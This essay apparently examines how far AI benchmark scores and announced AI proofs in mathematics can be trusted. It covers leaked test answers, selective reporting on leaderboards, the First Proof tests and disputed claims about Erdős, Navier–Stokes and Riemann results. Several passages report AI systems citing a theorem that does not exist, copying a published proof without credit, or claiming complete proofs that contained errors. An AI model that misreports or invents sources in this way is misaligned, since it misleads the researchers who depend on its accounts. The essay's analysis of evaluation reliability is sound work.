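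Even so, remembering an answer is different from knowing a project well. A programmer who has used Django for years can find the right file quickly, and an employer would consider that a skill. The disguise removes both advantages, so the drops in the table are better read as upper estimates of how much leaked answers raised the scores.

### Are the gains real?

Inflation of three to eleven points makes small differences between scores unreliable. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it, and leakage could account for the entire rise. In the disguised test, GPT-5.4-mini lost its two-point lead over GPT-5.1. DeepSeek had led both by about 26 points or more, and it remained well ahead.

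Leakage is a much less plausible explanation for gains made over several years. Wu and colleagues found that the relative drop on clean tasks shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model, so scores on the clean tasks rose even faster than the published ones. They conclude that the benchmark still reflects a genuine trend, despite the leaks.

OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name missing from the task description. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a model that hadn't seen the answers could not score much above 84%, and a higher score would suggest a leak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the first reasons to suspect a leak.

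OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in which its checks had found fewer and milder leaks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete repairs pass. But even if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would explain only about 30 points of the 57-point gain.

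### Choosing which score to report

A developer can also raise a score by trying several versions or settings and reporting the best result. Settings alone can make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's announcement leads with the higher score. Both scores are accurate, and a customer whose software preserves the model's reasoning would probably care more about the higher one. But comparing that score with another model's score in the standard harness would be misleading.

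Singh and colleagues found a less visible version of the problem on Chatbot Arena. The site let some developers test many models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had also received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. (Several of the paper's contributors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.)

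LMArena, which runs the site, rejected the conclusions. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it promises to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple versions, and argues that the bias from choosing the best one "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. Suppose 27 equally good versions get 2,000 votes each. The luckiest will look about two standard errors better than it is, but if it then gets 18,000 new votes, the first 2,000 will be only a tenth of its total.

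That defence works when the versions' scores differ only by luck. If voters really prefer one version, new votes will confirm the choice instead of correcting it. The Decoder quotes LMArena's view that helping models suit people's preferences is "a positive thing", which may well be true for someone choosing a chatbot. But the ranking would still be weak evidence that Meta trains better models than a rival that tested only one version, or that the winning model is better at anything other than pleasing voters.

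It also matters whether the public gets the model that people voted for. In April 2025, the site said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena (2026), as the site is now called, requires developers who test models early to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they intend to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that Arena permanently publish every score and limit developers to perhaps three private versions at a time.

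### When a test runs out of questions

A benchmark can lose its value without a leak. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, to its FrontierMath benchmark. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending weeks on a short research project and turning the result into a question whose answer a program could check. The best score at the time was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports.

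The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 problems and removed seven. This hardly affects the comparison, because even if all 19 had been impossible in their original form, the early score on the rest would have been only about 8%.

A leak is a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares how GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, did on those problems and on the ones Epoch had held back. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, the reverse of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. With samples this small,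 a leak that raised scores by ten points could easily go undetected, but one large enough to explain a rise from 5% to 97.6% would probably have shown up.

Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch keeps private. Even a much better model could get only one more right, so the test is no longer useful for comparing the best models. Scores were already too coarse to show some differences between weaker models. Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, both scored 87.8%, although Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science and Fable 5 scored 21.4%. Tests that are too hard are also poor for comparing models. Four of the five models tested on the 68 Erdős conjectures scored zero.

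Saturation limits what a benchmark can show about which model is better more than what it can show about how often a model succeeds. Astra's score is still good evidence that it can solve nearly all problems of this kind, even if the next model matches it. A few years ago, that ability would have been remarkable in any system.

### What benchmarks do well

Wu and colleagues could adjust the SWE-bench scores because every system had attempted the same tasks and the leaderboard recorded which ones each had solved. Nobody could make the same adjustment to a collection of announced theorems. The number of problems attempted is also known in a fixed test. Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model the same conjectures and the same budget, so their results included the failures.

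Leaks can make failures more informative. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that the ten best submissions consistently failed even though the repairs were probably in their training data. In 16 of these, the systems looked in the wrong part of the code. A system that can't fix a bug after training on the solution is unlikely to do better on a similar bug that is new to it. For the same reason, Epoch expects failures on its Erdős problems to remain useful after solutions appear online. It also plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ended and compare all models on the rest.

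Repeated tests also show how reliable a system is in ordinary use. On SRE-Bench, where models have to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had the same chance of success on every task and every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. Its failures were therefore mostly repeated failures on particular tasks, and a user with one of those tasks would gain little by asking again.

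## Tests whose answers were kept from the model

A model can't have trained on an answer that nobody has made public. Mathematicians often have such answers, because they prove small results on the way to a larger paper and may not release them for months. If a model solves one of these problems in the meantime, its success has use-novelty, because the answer played no part in building the model. The result isn't a new discovery, though, since somebody already knew it.

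A group of mathematicians runs First Proof, a series of tests based on this principle. They set ten problems in February 2026, ten more in June and another ten in October.

### February: ten public problems and a week to solve them

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research that they had already answered with proofs of about five pages or less. They posted the answers encrypted and released the readable versions about a week later. Until then, anyone could try any AI system on the questions. The organisers didn't grade the attempts and warned that the set wasn't a benchmark, because it was too small and had no grading scheme.

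OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model that was still in training that week. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that at least five of the proofs are probably correct, and that the company no longer believes a sixth that it first thought was correct. The model solved problems 9 and 10 at the start, and later versions solved others. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. The five successes therefore came from several versions of the model with some help from human judgement, and nobody outside the company could check how much that judgement contributed.

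The answers were also less secret than the organisers had hoped. Martin Hairer had once posted a short sketch of the proof for his question on his homepage, and GPT-5.2 Pro cited it as if it were a full proof. Tamara Kolda thought the best AI answer to her question, problem 10, was better than her own, then searched the web and found its main idea in an older paper. Problem 9 closely resembled a theorem that its contributor had published in 2024. Problems 9 and 10 were the first two that OpenAI's model solved, but they are the weakest evidence of its ability because publicly available models had already produced correct or nearly correct answers to both in the organisers' own trials.

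### June: four systems under the same rules

For the next batch, the organisers ran the tests themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system could use only models available to the public. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to produce its proofs, with internet access but no human help. Thirty specialists then graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

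| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and others) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, no harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Between them, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. UCLA's harness passed the same five as the model it was built on, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil, whose team included Liam Price, submitted nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers returned errors. The organisers think ProofCouncil would probably have passed it, which may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven". Timeouts also corrupted part of Momus's run. With only ten problems, one server fault can change a system's score by ten percentage points.

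The contributors said in advance how hard they had found their problems, but this was a poor guide to which ones the systems could solve. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four or five months on work that led to problem 6, which concerns a kind of lattice built from a tree. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11, and all three referees found the proof correct and complete. Larry Guth had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on problem 4, in geometry. Every system failed to solve it, including ProofCouncil, which spent $951 on the attempt. ChatGPT cited a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

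Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, offers a partial explanation in Castelvecchi (2026), *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. She thinks the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Problem 2 fits this explanation very well. Problem 6 doesn't fit it especially well, because Greene and McCoy say there is little literature on the conjecture it came from and that their argument is unlike the closest paper.

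### A proof that followed an older proof

You can make a Möbius band by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and joining its ends, unless the strip is too short for its width. Richard Schwartz proved that the length must be more than √3 times the width, settling a conjecture that had been open for almost 50 years. For problem 2, he replaced the smoothly bent paper with a surface made of triangles that stretch and shrink in certain ways, and asked for a proof that the limit is still √3. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could do this fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years.

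Three of the four systems passed, all by adapting Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and kept his labels for points and lines, but never cited it. Its solution passed because the referees were told to put correctness first. Abouzaid and colleagues say a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

These proofs are good evidence that a system can find a relevant existing argument and apply it in a new setting, which is a large part of mathematical work, but poor evidence that it could have devised the argument itself. A system with access to Schwartz's paper faced a very different problem from a student who had never seen it, even though nobody had published the answer.

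Other solutions relied less on earlier work. Problem 5 was to determine whether a certain randomly driven equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Its three contributors had needed four or five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil used a different method that gave a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also claimed a complete proof but misquoted a result at the crucial step, a mistake the organisers say a non-expert would have had trouble spotting. In an article from Harvard FAS, Abouzaid describes "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the batch's main findings.

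### October: penalties for wrong proofs

The October test scored correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer. If a correct proof scores 1 and a worthless one −1, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more likely than not to be right. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, counting a solution as correct if it scored at least 0.5. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra without a harness solved seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none.

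Siege declined five of the ten problems and was right on three of the five it attempted. That may be more useful to a mathematician than ten confident proofs with four correct, because an expert must spend hours reading each wrong proof.

According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), both ProofCouncil and MerLean used Astra, along with other models. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra alone, but MerLean did worse, so a harness can apparently hurt as well as help. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, against $36 for Astra (First Proof, 2026). Citation had improved, but referees still found it adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

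Humanize ran on Kimi K3, a downloadable model. Every one of its proofs contained major errors, and the referees thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was ten months old. In May, Epoch AI had measured a lag of only about four months between downloadable and closed models across general benchmarks. Developers of downloadable models may have tuned them more closely to public benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. But research proofs may also be a particular weakness of these models, and results from one harness are limited evidence about all of them. First Proof plans to test the two kinds of model separately in January 2027.

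### Why the scores don't add up across batches

The batches are not comparable enough to combine into a single score out of thirty or to treat as a record of steady progress. Nobody graded the February attempts officially. Proofs could run to eight pages in June and twelve in October, and only the October scoring punished wrong answers. The companies' models had also changed, so adding ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five successes to Astra's seven, for 12 out of 20, does not give the success rate of any system.

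First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. For ProofCouncil, that is true only if the problem it lost to server errors counts as solved. For OpenAI's model, the rise from five to seven is weak evidence by itself. If the two models were equally good and the two sets equally hard, chance would produce a gain at least that large about a quarter of the time. (Astra's higher scores on many other tests are better evidence that it improved.)

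First Proof's ten problems are enough to distinguish systems with very different success rates. A score of seven out of ten is about 270 times as likely from a system that solves 60% of such problems as from one that solves 20%. But that score is about equally likely from systems that solve 60% and 80%, so First Proof can't show which of two closely matched leading models is better.

The June problems had also been filtered. In April, the contributors tried their candidates on several models, including ordinary versions of ChatGPT 5.5, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two candidates after models found published results from which the answers followed quickly, and the models solved none of the remaining ten. The filter makes sense in a test of proving rather than searching, but a mathematician who brings her own problems to a chatbot applies no such filter and would be happy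 with an answer from the literature. If the two dropped problems had stayed in and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved both, its score would have been seven out of twelve.

The filter also makes it unfair to compare the models used in it with later ones. The ordinary version of ChatGPT 5.5 scored zero on these ten problems partly because the organisers had removed two others that it or its rivals could solve.

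Finally, the models had to be public, which excluded some of the strongest. Castelvecchi mentions Google's Aletheia, a system built for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The June results therefore cover only what a mathematician could buy that month, and other AI systems might have done better.

### Contests, and why freshness may matter more than repetition

Contests have produced problems with secret answers for much longer. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new ones each year. OpenAI says that one of its general-purpose models scored 35 of the 42 points in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. Hundreds of strong students attempt the same problems, so their scores show how often people solve them, whereas First Proof has only each contributor's estimate of the difficulty.

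Contests are a narrow test. Abouzaid and colleagues call contest mathematics an artificial domain that doesn't reflect how researchers work. Contest problems are new, but they resemble earlier ones, and both students and models can train on decades of those. A gold medal is excellent evidence that a system can solve olympiad problems, but much weaker evidence that it can prove a lemma that nobody designed to be solvable in an afternoon.

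In 2025, D. Sculley and colleagues at Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, argued that competitions should be the gold standard for testing AI models. They consider leaked answers the hardest problem in evaluation, and competition organisers have long experience of keeping answers from entrants. They also think fresh tasks matter more than being able to repeat a test exactly.

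Scientists usually want to be able to repeat an experiment so they can catch mistakes. But repeating a test on a later model is useful only if that model hasn't trained on the answers, and this becomes less likely every month after the test is published. Competitions can instead keep the same method and change the questions, but then, as with First Proof, nobody can be sure that two sets of questions are equally hard.

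An organiser can also keep one set of tasks hidden and reuse it. ARC Prize does this with some of its interactive puzzles, and found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It calls the set "semi-private" because testing a model on a company's servers requires sending the tasks there. First Proof had the same problem in February, when its trial questions could stay on Google's servers for three days and on OpenAI's for thirty. In April, it used a service that promised not to keep any data.

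### Questions from papers the model is too young to have read

A tester can wait for researchers to publish their results, rather than asking for unpublished ones, and then question models whose training had already ended. RealMath automatically collects theorems from recent papers and turns them into questions with short answers. Jenne and colleagues name two similar projects, LemmaBench and arXivMath, and say that both chose recent papers because of the risk of contamination. Collecting published theorems takes far less work than First Proof, where a typical contributor might have only a few suitable problems a year. But a model with web access can look up the paper, and a theorem may have appeared in lecture notes months earlier, before the model's training ended.

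In experimental science, researchers can test a model by having it predict a result. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues took abstracts of neuroscience papers from 2023 and wrote a second version of each with the findings changed. They asked language models and neuroscientists which version was real. The models averaged 81% and the neuroscientists 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Luo's team looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none, although some of the papers could have been online as drafts before 2023. The test supports the claim that models can tell a likely finding from an unlikely one. It provides little evidence about whether they could have made the findings, because choosing between two abstracts is much easier than working out what to measure.

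Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* describes a competition in which automated methods predict whether a published claim will hold up in a new sample of data. A model may well have trained on the original paper, but that doesn't give it the answer while the new results are unpublished.

### Models that know only the past

A more ambitious test is to train a model only on old texts and see whether it predicts later discoveries. In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a simple program to learn which words occur in similar contexts, using abstracts of materials-science papers published before a given year. From the materials nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics (materials that turn heat into electricity), they listed those the program most associated with the word "thermoelectric". Over the next five years, materials in the top 50 were on average eight times as likely as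 random ones to be studied as thermoelectrics.

The program succeeded on evidence it couldn't have used. But it predicted which materials scientists would study, and scientists sometimes study materials that turn out to be useless. Random materials are also a weak comparison. The advantage fell to about three times when the team compared the list only with materials whose calculated electrical properties were suitable.

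The same test could be run on a modern language model by training it only on text up to 1904 and asking it to come up with the theory of relativity. Far less text survives from that period than modern models are usually trained on. Scanned books also often carry the wrong date or a later editor's introduction, and even one page about Einstein let in this way could spoil the experiment.

The people running the test would also be a source of leaks, because they know the answer. They could supply much of the theory just by asking whether the speed of light might be the same for every observer. If they read a thousand of the model's speculations and picked out the one that sounds like Einstein, they would be fitting the result to the answer, even if the training text contained no leaks. First Proof avoids this by fixing the questions in advance and allowing each system one attempt.

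### What a hidden answer can't supply

A well-run test with hidden answers provides most of the information missing from an announced discovery. In the June and October batches, anyone can see how many problems each system attempted, what it cost and that nobody helped it. The records also show the failures, including the line where a proof went wrong. The batches are therefore better evidence of how often a system succeeds, or how it compares with others, than a famous theorem whose discoverer doesn't report the other attempts.

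These tests provide less evidence that a system can solve very hard problems. Someone has already solved each problem, usually in weeks or months, with a proof short enough to meet the page limit. Solving one therefore cannot show that a system can do what mathematicians have tried and failed to do.

The questions also contain hints that an open problem lacks. Schwartz's problem stated that the limit was √3, so the systems did not have to guess the number or work out whether the statement was true. In February, the organisers told models in the prompt that the question had an answer. Price and Barreto had found that a model made less progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so even this assurance may help.

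Outsiders also have to trust that the contributors kept their answers to themselves, and the test can be used only once. Jiang and colleagues ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the June and October problems after the answers were public. They report full solutions to nine problems in each set, including Guth's, which none of the four systems had solved in June. They cut off web access, and Astra, which they used for the October problems, went on sale before those answers came out. But language models did the grading, and thirty referees might not have agreed that all nine solutions in each set were complete. The team also lifted the time limit for two of the October problems.

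The people who set one of the June problems knew only part of the answer. Some weights add up to 1, and each is kept with probability p. The problem was to find every p for which the kept total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had proved that this holds when p is at most 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a conjecture almost 40 years old, and they suspected that it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil didn't find that connection, but it proved that the statement fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and that it holds when p = 2/k for any whole number k from 6 upwards. As far as the referees could tell, nobody had proved the 2/k cases before.

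## Announced discoveries in mathematics

Most AI discoveries in mathematics become public when a company or a user announces them. Such an announcement is like a case report in medicine, in which a doctor describes one patient who recovered after an unusual treatment. The report can show that the patient recovered, but not how many other patients had the treatment and stayed ill. Readers can still learn a lot from an announcement by asking whether the result was new, how many attempts there were, how much people helped, and how often such results turn up anyway.

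### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found the solutions in published papers. His online list had marked the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted the post, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash. Futurism's *Do the Math* concluded that the chatbot had apparently just copied "someone else's homework".

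The episode is evidence that a model can find existing solutions in the literature, but it doesn't support the claim that a model can solve open problems. Finding a solution that the list's curator had missed is still useful, and a community record of AI work on Erdős problems includes literature searches for 77 of them.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for Problem 397, and the AI tool Aristotle translated it into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that China had set the same problem in 2012 when choosing its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Outsiders can't tell whether the model had trained on a solution or worked out the proof itself. The examiners had expected strong teenagers to be able to solve the problem in a few hours, so an original proof would be evidence of contest-level ability, which earlier models had already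 shown.

The solution to Problem 728, which Price and Barreto found with GPT-5.2 the same month, has a stronger claim to being new, because searches have found no earlier one. Liu describes the problem as open but minor, and within reach of known methods. The proof is good evidence that the model could sometimes settle an open problem, but weak evidence that it could settle one that experts had tried and failed to solve.

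### How often "new" results turn out to be old

The community record gives a rough idea of how often an apparently new result has a precedent. *From Solvers to Research* summarises it in two columns. One counts different problems, and the other counts entries, of which a problem can have several. Among the results that AI systems produced with little human involvement and that seemed new at the time, 57 problems (61 entries) still have no known precedent, and 24 (25 entries) turned out to have one. The share of results that people later matched to earlier literature is therefore

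24 / (57 + 24) ≈ 30%

by problems, and 25 out of 86, or 29%, by entries.

This is only an estimate, because the record's categories overlap and its quality is mixed. The share could also rise if people find precedents for some of the 57. The estimate excludes 37 problems whose related literature was known from the start. A Google study examined 700 problems that Bloom's list marked as open. The researchers counted 13 as addressed, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature.

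A 30% risk that an apparently new result is old matters much more for a single result than for a collection. If five such results each independently carried that risk, the chance that all five were old would be only about 0.2%. So a reader can be confident that AI systems have solved some open Erdős problems while doubting any particular announcement. The risk is also much smaller for famous problems, because many specialists would recognise an earlier solution.

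### The unit-distance disproof

The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 is much stronger evidence. Experts had studied the conjecture for decades, and the nine mathematicians who examined the disproof knew the subject well enough to find precedents for its techniques. They found none for the theorem. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, said that the model had failed to credit "very similar ideas in the literature". She would call that "professional malpractice" in a person who knew of those ideas, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

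People seem to have helped mainly with the exposition, but the number of attempts is unclear. OpenAI said it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", which does not specify how many problems there were.

Days later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. A second success makes it less likely that the first was a fluke. However, if Mythos began work after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic already knew that an AI system could solve the problem. If anyone also told the model to look for a counterexample, that would have been a valuable hint, since most experts had believed the conjecture.

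### Ten results and an unknown number of failures

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten more results obtained with an internal version of Astra. They included tighter limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist. Groups are algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and a non-sofic group is one that finite structures cannot approximate in a particular way. People used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each.

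OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" but doesn't give the number of problems the company tried. It puts the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000, which seems to cover only the ten successes. If the model had solved one problem in twenty, and failures cost as much as successes, the total would have been about $40,000. At one in 400, it would have been about $800,000. The results would be impressive in either case, but a mathematician deciding whether to pay for an attempt would want to know the approximate success rate.

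Some mathematicians complained about how OpenAI credited earlier work. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He accused the company of "running roughshod over the work of others". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge said that the key step in the work on groups combines ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas, and put more of the blame on the company's publicity. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports these complaints and OpenAI's response. The company said that it takes responsibility for the results' correctness, is meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates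 to the paper.

The complaints also affect how much the results show about Astra's ability. OpenAI originally said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but later changed the wording. Solving a problem that has stumped experts for ten years is better evidence of ability than solving one for which they have recently published the main ingredients. However, the later of Fournier-Facio's two papers had been in print for seven years, and apparently nobody had combined it with the earlier one to get this result. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called Astra's argument "creative and at the same time elementary". The result is good evidence that Astra can find a productive combination of published ideas that specialists have missed.

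### Ideas that reach a model before publication

Liu also mentions that researchers in the field raised the possibility that some key ideas in the August results had come from their own unpublished work. This form of contamination is specific to discoveries. A mathematician might describe a half-finished proof to a chatbot, and the developer might later train a model on the conversation. Or she might tell a colleague who knows someone at the company, and that person might then choose the problem or suggest the approach in a prompt.

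A literature search can't rule this out, because there is no publication to find. The problem may get worse as the tools improve, since more mathematicians will use them for unpublished work.

Such a dispute arose over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem allows such a force, but Liu objects that the version without one is harder, more interesting, and the real Millennium Problem.

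OpenAI reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, exchanging about 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Translating the proof into Lean took another 17 hours. These figures describe a successful effort in unusual detail, but they don't show how many other problems similar teams of agents have tried and failed to solve.

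Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had been preparing related results with considerable help from AI. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, can also break down under a smooth force. Tao (2026) explains that they extended a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy starts with a flow and adds a small, rapidly varying disturbance in one place. The slower motion amplifies the disturbance exponentially until it dominates the flow, and the process then repeats with a still finer disturbance. Earlier versions needed a force that was not perfectly smooth. Tao says "external events" forced the pair to release their work far earlier than planned.

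Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up this approach after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. It also says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the two months before the release could not have influenced its model, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Buckmaster has made further allegations about private conversations with the company, including remarks he took as threats to his career. OpenAI disputes his account, and the technology news site TNW found no independent account of what happened. TNW notes that researchers currently have only a company's word that its tools are safe to use on unpublished work.

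Even if Buckmaster is right, it is unclear how much the hint would have helped. If there were 32 plausible approaches and OpenAI heard which one was working, the hint would be five bits on Gowers's measure. A team of 10,000 agents could have managed without it by assigning about 300 agents to each approach. A hint about how to carry out the hardest step could have helped far more. So the dispute matters a great deal for credit, but it matters less for whether the agents could prove such a theorem, unless OpenAI received detailed ideas. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster himself wrote that the bigger story was "the sheer magnitude of what frontier models can now do".

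### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero lies on a particular vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. On the same day, he and Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force.

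There is little doubt that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is new, because the hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof also counters the suspicion, raised by earlier announcements, that AI companies were publicising whichever famous problems happened to be easy for their models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Some selection remains, because a solution to another of the great problems would have impressed people nearly as much. But if there were six such problems, a likelihood ratio of 100 for a single attempt would fall only to about 93.

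Few people expected the proof so soon. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance of anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year. These forecasts show roughly how improbable the proof was on a common view of what AI systems could do, so people who held that view should revise it considerably.

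In an earlier attempt in August, an unreleased Claude model failed to prove the hypothesis over two sessions. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that it explored 650 unsuccessful ideas before coordinating about 60 further agents. It did raise the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct" of the original request. Reporting the 650 failed ideas is unusually candid, but the figure doesn't show how often Claude succeeds on other problems.

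Alpöge helped a great deal with the later proof. In the note that Mowshowitz quotes, he says he had the pair work on combining two ideas in a simplified setting, then guided them to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. His example involves a construction called a theta lift, which the proof applies repeatedly. Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts for a sum of length X, and Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

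This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that made the model. Still, it shows that the claim "Claude can prove the Riemann hypothesis" should include the condition that an outstanding number theorist was working with it. His guidance may have been essential, but the August failure doesn't establish that, because the two attempts differed in other ways too. Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to the proof begins with an OpenAI announcement in October, which the August model couldn't have used.

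### What a formal proof settles

Formal proof is the most reliable way to settle whether a theorem is correct. Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines, which was too long for anyone to check by reading. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it based on four checks. The formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people confirmed that the code compiles. Two independent comparison tools showed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

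The first check was fairly easy because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. Nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

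Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the hypothesis was true before they understood why. Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof runs to 265 pages and still depends on thirteen intermediate claims that it does not prove. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the proof as the least "digested" of three results announced that day. People can't say how many of the proof's ideas are new until they have extracted them.

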